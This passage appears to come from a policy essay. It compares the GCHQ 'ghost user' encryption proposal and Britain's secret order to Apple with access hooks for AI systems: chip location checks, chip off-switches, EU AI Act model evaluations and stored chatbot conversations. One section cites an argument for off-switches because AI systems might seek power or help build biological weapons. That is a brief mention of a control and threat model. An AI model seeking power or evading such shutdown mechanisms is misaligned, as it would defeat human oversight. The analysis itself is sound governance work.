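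The Assembly debated the amendments on 20 March 2025. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2025), the official transcript, the interior minister, Bruno Retailleau, promises that there will be no backdoor and no ghost between sender and recipient. Each platform would propose its own technique, he said, and a commission chaired by a representative of the national cybersecurity agency would check it. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori of the National Rally replied that deputies could call it a backdoor, a ghost user or a vulnerability, but it would weaken encryption all the same. (He cited Salt Typhoon as a warning, but mistook the hackers' name for that of a backdoor in American law.)

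Retailleau cited two examples as evidence that a solution existed: a system Apple announced in 2021 for detecting images of child abuse, and WhatsApp's ability to read a message when its recipient reports it. Neither example gives his claim much support. As the deputy Éric Bothorel pointed out, Apple's system compared file fingerprints and did not open private conversations. WhatsApp's reporting function works only if a participant wants the company to see the message, and drug traffickers are unlikely to report one another.

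Supporters, including Sébastien Huyghe, also argued that the text itself made it illegal to weaken encryption. But a legal ban doesn't mean there is a way to give police readable messages while keeping everyone else as safe as before. If a ghost was ruled out, a provider would still have had to change its app, for instance by making the phone send police a second copy of each message. The Socialist deputy Paul Christophle preferred the existing power to hack a suspect's phone. He said hacking gives police access to all the apps on a single phone, whereas the amendment would weaken an app for everyone who used it. The Assembly rejected the amendments by 119 votes to 24.

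Florent Boudié, who chaired the law committee and had spoken against the amendments, later studied the question for the prime minister. According to *WhatsApp, Telegram… un rapport remis au gouvernement défend la confidentialité des messages* (Paquette and Rees, 2026), the report he delivered that autumn defended the confidentiality of messages and made 17 recommendations.

By then the dispute had moved to a bill on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Article 16 bis of the bill would have barred the state from imposing backdoors on encrypted messaging. The bill had been stuck for more than a year, and Journal du Net's *Loi résilience* (2026) reported that France faced action in the European courts over its delay in adopting one of the directives involved. On 9 November 2026, the government tried to end the deadlock by giving up its plans for backdoors. Loupia's *Loi "résilience"* (2026)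 noted that the promise lasted only until the end of the parliamentary session.

The next day, the Assembly deleted Article 16 bis by 69 votes to 37 (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Loi Résilience*). The vote removed a proposed ban but did not require any company to install a backdoor. A later government remains free to ask Parliament for that requirement. On 17 November, the Assembly passed the whole bill at first reading by 464 votes to 64.

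### Britain: the order to Apple

The main British case since 2019 concerns files in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, rather than a hidden participant in a chat. Apple normally holds the keys to most of this data and can give police readable copies under a warrant. Its optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the files.

In February 2025, Apple withdrew the feature from British users after the government gave it a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with warrants. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judged that Apple appeared to have complied by withdrawing it. That would not have been enough if the notice also covered people abroad, as American officials believed. On 19 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National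 Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop a demand that would have opened Americans' encrypted data. But on 1 October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September.

Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, recount the litigation in their ruling of 19 November 2026. Apple first went to the tribunal in early 2025. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret, but in April the tribunal revealed who the parties were and what the case was about. It later dismissed that claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second one in July 2026. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate complaint that the organisation brought in 2025 with Liberty and two others.

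The government argued in the new case that confirming or denying the notice's existence would damage national security. The tribunal disagreed and confirmed that Apple had received the notice. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges found the government had broken its own policy of silence. They concluded that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice. The government had also allowed Apple to discuss it with senior American officials.

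The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Two of Apple's five grounds can be heard entirely in public: whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use a notice to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on the second, it could become much harder to use a notice to require a ghost user, because the company would have to weaken a security feature of its app to add one.

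Access to iCloud could give police years of someone's stored files, including messages saved in a backup, whereas a ghost receives only what people send after it joins. But Apple told its British customers that they could no longer use the stronger protection, so they could decide what to keep in iCloud. Users would get no such notice of a ghost, which would work only if the app still looked as secure as before.

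### "Transparency is essential"

The Apple case is also a test of Levy and Robinson's sixth principle, under which they had suggested peer review and public audit. For about 21 months, the British government refused to admit that it had given Apple a notice, while its officials discussed the notice with journalists. The public got confirmation because a tribunal overruled the government. Even then, the judges issued two further judgments that they could not publish.

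There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, because suspects could work out which services to avoid if the government confirmed which companies had received notices. That argument was weak in Apple's case, because the company had publicly withdrawn a feature and the notice was already world news. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security whom Martin quoted, argued that an order that could remove a service from millions of people is not like a live police operation and should not have the same protection. Levy and Robinson had themselves expected the details of any access system to become public, and they doubted that criminals would simply switch services.

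After the ruling, a government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help police and intelligence agencies. The public cannot check that description while the notice's text is secret. Users, experts and most members of Parliament also could not have judged beforehand whether the notice met the other five principles.

No ghost user is publicly known, but one could exist, because under the same secrecy a company ordered to build one could not say so without permission. A ghost user would probably be harder to keep secret than an order about keys on Apple's servers, though, because the code that hides it would have to run on users' phones, where independent researchers could look for it.

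## Comparing the proposal with access built into AI systems

Some governments and researchers want AI systems to include ways for an outside authority to inspect, monitor or disable them. Here, "access hook" means any such function that a law requires. Writers on AI chips have compared access hooks with the Clipper chip and with the FBI's dispute with Apple. None appears to have compared them with the ghost user proposal, although it is a closer match in one respect, because a company would have to build a function into a product that many people use so that an authority could act against a few of them.

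### The Clipper chip as a warning

The most prominent comparison is in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which David Reber Jr., the company's security chief, wrote in August 2025. Nvidia designs the GPUs, or processors, that do much of the world's AI computing. Reber argued that a built-in means of disabling them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper chip as a precedent, saying that researchers found flaws in it, its design gave attackers a central target, and users lost confidence.

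The history supports him only in part. Clipper's most famous flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, damaged the government's access, not users' privacy. With each call, Clipper sent a block of data that let investigators recover the key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from replacing the block. Only 65,536 such checksums are possible, so a user could try false blocks until the other chip accepted one, and then hold an encrypted conversation that the police could not open. AI chips could have the same problem, because their owners may be the people with most reason to attack an access hook.

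The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) also cited Clipper's severe privacy and security vulnerabilities but still urged the US government to speed up research on governance functions in AI chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compared Nvidia's stance with Apple's in the San Bernardino case. That comparison is looser because Nvidia was opposing an idea rather than a court order, as Apple was.

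### Checking where a chip is

The United States restricts exports of the most capable AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill directing regulators to track exported chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The later Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025 and Foster co-sponsored, focuses on tracking.

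*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the annual defence bill in June, contains a later version of the act. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip, but it need not be in the chip. Inspectors could visit a data centre and count the chips, a trusted company could certify periodically that it still controlled them, or the chips could answer a "ping" from a trusted server.

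The ping works because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key and sends it back. Southern China is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the round trip would take at least 13 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. Its owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the private key to a machine near the server.

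The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks for chips, argues that they are neither a backdoor nor a kill switch because the software would be transparent, controlled by the chip's owner, and unable to slow or stop the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The concern is fair, since any added software can contain a mistake. But an intruder would gain less from a tool that can only report a location than from one that can add a hidden listener or turn a machine off.

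The industry's position has been inconsistent. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that Nvidia's resistance is commercial, because foreign customers who distrust its chips over a tracker or a backdoor may buy from someone else.

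Nvidia already has software that can do some of this work. Its Fleet Intelligence tool sends readings from GPUs to an online service, and Nvidia originally described it as optional, read-only and unable to change how a chip operates. Dylan Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI computing, to use the tool outside the United States. Reber had distinguished such software from a backdoor partly because it was optional and users controlled it. Neoclouds can no longer refuse it outside the United States, although Nvidia made that decision and no law yet requires it.

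The act was close to passing in early December 2026. A House committee had voted 42 to 0 for it, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval needed, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the government would need the equivalent of ten more employees to run the scheme, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

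Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to a chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* described a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June wording is weaker than a prohibition, since it leaves the department's other export powers unchanged and lets the department require enhanced mechanisms after further study.

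### Inspecting a model

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, when the information a developer has supplied is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission can also investigate the most capable models for risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

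The Commission can ask for access through the interface that software developers use to send requests to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request must give the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers from 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

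Article 92 of the EU AI Act barely counts as access built into an AI system. It requires a developer to cooperate when the Commission asks but, unlike a British technical capability notice, does not make a company build anything in advance. The developer knows about the inspection and can challenge it. The Commission examines the company's product, and it can test a model without reading any customer's conversations.

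The main security risk is theft of source code or a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Both are valuable, and every extra copy is another target. The Commission could reduce this risk by testing models on the developer's own computers. A similar arrangement would be much harder with a ghost user, because the police need a readable copy of the messages.

### Conversations with AI assistants

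People tell AI assistants things they might otherwise tell a friend or a doctor, so police access to those conversations raises the same privacy concerns as access to messages. Unlike encrypted chat services, however, most assistants process the text in readable form on the company's servers. If the company keeps the conversation, it can give police a copy without altering the app, as an email provider can.

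The main protection is therefore for the company to delete conversations, but a court can suspend deletion. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit. The order affected millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI's obligation to keep saving new conversations ended that September.

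The ghost user is a much closer comparison when a company designs its AI service so that the company itself cannot read the text. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and WhatsApp announced a similar one in 2025 for AI features in its encrypted chats. Before sending a request, an Apple device checks that the server can prove it is running software listed in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only such a server can read it. To give police a copy, Apple would have to add a copying function to the published software or make devices accept software that is not in the log. Either change would resemble those needed to hide a ghost user from key transparency.

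An AI assistant in an encrypted chat can also be an extra participant, but one that is openly announced. If Alice asks Meta's assistant a question in a WhatsApp group, Meta receives the question, while the other messages remain encrypted. Bob, another member of the group, runs the risk that Alice will share his messages with the assistant, just as she could forward them to a person. A ghost user would receive the group's messages without Alice or Bob sharing them.

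### Five questions

The table compares the ghost user with each kind of access on the same questions. The entries for the ghost user and the chip off-switch are estimates, because neither has a settled design. The last column applies to an ordinary assistant whose company stores readable conversations.

| | Ghost user | Chip location check | Chip off-switch | Article 92 evaluation | Stored AI conversations |
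|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may not know about it? | The target and the target's contacts | Nobody, if the government publishes the rules | Nobody, if the government publishes the rules | The public, but not the developer | The user |
| Is the function in every copy? | Yes, in every copy of the app | In exported data-centre chips, unless inspectors count them instead | Yes, in every chip that the law covers | No | No, the company already has the text |
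| Who can trigger it? | The provider, under a warrant | Whoever runs the server, under Commerce Department rules | Whoever controls the signing keys | The European Commission | The company, under a legal order |
| Can outsiders audit it? | They could look for the code but not see each use | Yes, if the maker publishes the software | Partly, because hardware is hard to inspect | Appointed experts can take part | Mostly through published totals of requests |
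| Would the law block a repair? | Probably, if the repair exposed every hidden key | Probably not | Yes, if the repair removed the switch | No | Only if it banned services that the company cannot read |

Unlike most forms of access built into AI systems, the ghost depends on secrecy. The security engineer Alec Muffett suggested, half-jokingly, that every chat should show a "GCHQBot" as a full participant. This would end the deception, but few suspects would discuss a crime in front of it. A location check still works when the chip's owner knows about it, and an inspection can still be useful when the developer knows about it, though the developer might prepare for the tests. Governments can therefore publish much more about these forms of access than they could about a ghost's targets.

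Green objected that the ghost proposal would end up making the law protect a security flaw. This objection also applies more to some kinds of built-in access than to others. A ghost depends on such a flaw, but a location check needs a chip that can prove its identity and that nobody can impersonate. Nvidia could fix flaws in that proof without harming the check, and the government would want it to. The objection applies more to an off-switch, because customers may regard the switch itself as the flaw.

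### The case for an off-switch in a chip

Suppose Congress went further than the Chip Security Act and required exported AI chips to stop working unless they held a current licence. Each chip would contain the licensing authority's public key. Every month, the authority would sign a new licence for each chip, and the chip would check the signature before continuing. The authority could disable a chip by not renewing its licence. This would work even on a smuggled chip kept offline, provided its owner could not turn back the chip's clock.

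Such a switch could stop a smuggled chip from running. With only a location check, American officials could learn that a chip had reached China, investigate the seller and refuse future exports, but the chip would keep running. A chip that would stop within a month would be worth much less to a smuggler. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues that switches would make AI governance more robust against both theft and diversion.

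The paper also makes a safety argument. An AI developer might discover that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Governments might then need to stop similar work quickly, including at companies that disagreed about the danger or had not heard of it. Ordering each data centre to shut down would take time, and some operators might refuse. The paper suggests requiring several parties to authorise the use of chips, so that no single government would control them.

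Licensing through chips could also support international agreements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that it could give countries confidence that others were following shared safety rules, and so make them more willing to accept limits themselves. This is an advantage over promises that nobody can check, but it depends on rivals trusting the chips, which would be difficult if one of them had designed the licensing mechanism.

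### The case against it

Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He noted that Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a wrongful shutdown could be dangerous. A law limited to data-centre chips, such as the Chip Security Act, would avoid many of these cases but not all, because hospitals and public services also rent computing from data centres.

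His fear of hackers is well founded, but the harm they could do depends on the design. If chips obeyed a signed shutdown command, anyone who stole the signing key could turn them off. With expiring licences, the thief could instead issue false licences and keep smuggled chips running. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to block renewals, and a long failure of the authority's servers would have the same effect. Longer licences would reduce that danger but give smugglers more time.

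The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) emphasises the cost to American chipmakers and the fear that Washington could unilaterally shut down a customer's computers. It adds that American politicians would be outraged if another country put such a switch in products sold to the United States. This is a strong objection to a switch that one government controls. Shared control would partly answer it, but a dispute between governments could then delay a shutdown in an emergency.

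### The off-switch under GCHQ's six principles

Under the first principle, the government would have to show that it has a legitimate need and that no less intrusive method is available. Enforcing export law is a legitimate need, but inspections and location checks are less intrusive, so the government should first show that they have failed. The case for access on safety grounds is stronger for chips held abroad by someone who will not cooperate than for data centres on American soil, where officials can order the operator to stop and, if necessary, cut off the power.

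The second principle is that investigators' methods should keep up with technology. EFF complained that the ghost proposal instead made technology accommodate investigators, and the complaint applies equally to a switch. A switch would easily satisfy the third principle, that access will sometimes fail. It could not reach chips already sold without it or chips from makers in other countries, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats protection against tampering by states as an unsolved problem.

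An off-switch would be hardest to reconcile with the fourth principle, which rules out unfettered power. Levy and Robinson's safeguard was a manual step in every request, but for safety purposes a switch would have to work quickly, since it might need to stop thousands of chips at once. Licensing each chip separately would help the authority act against one smuggler, but whoever controlled the licensing system could still refuse to renew every licence. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any large shutdown would be a better safeguard than a promise of restraint.

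The fifth principle protects the trust between a company and its customers. Nvidia's customers now expect to control the chips they buy, so a switch would fundamentally change that relationship. But it would not have to deceive them, because they could read the licence conditions before paying. A foreign customer might accept those conditions in exchange for chips that the United States would otherwise refuse to export. Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department would consider a similar exchange, in which chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries.

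An off-switch could meet the sixth principle, transparency, much better than a ghost user could. The government could publish the design, invite researchers to attack it, and announce each shutdown and explain the reasons for it. Even if officials said nothing, the operator of a disabled data centre would notice that its chips had stopped and could challenge the decision in court.
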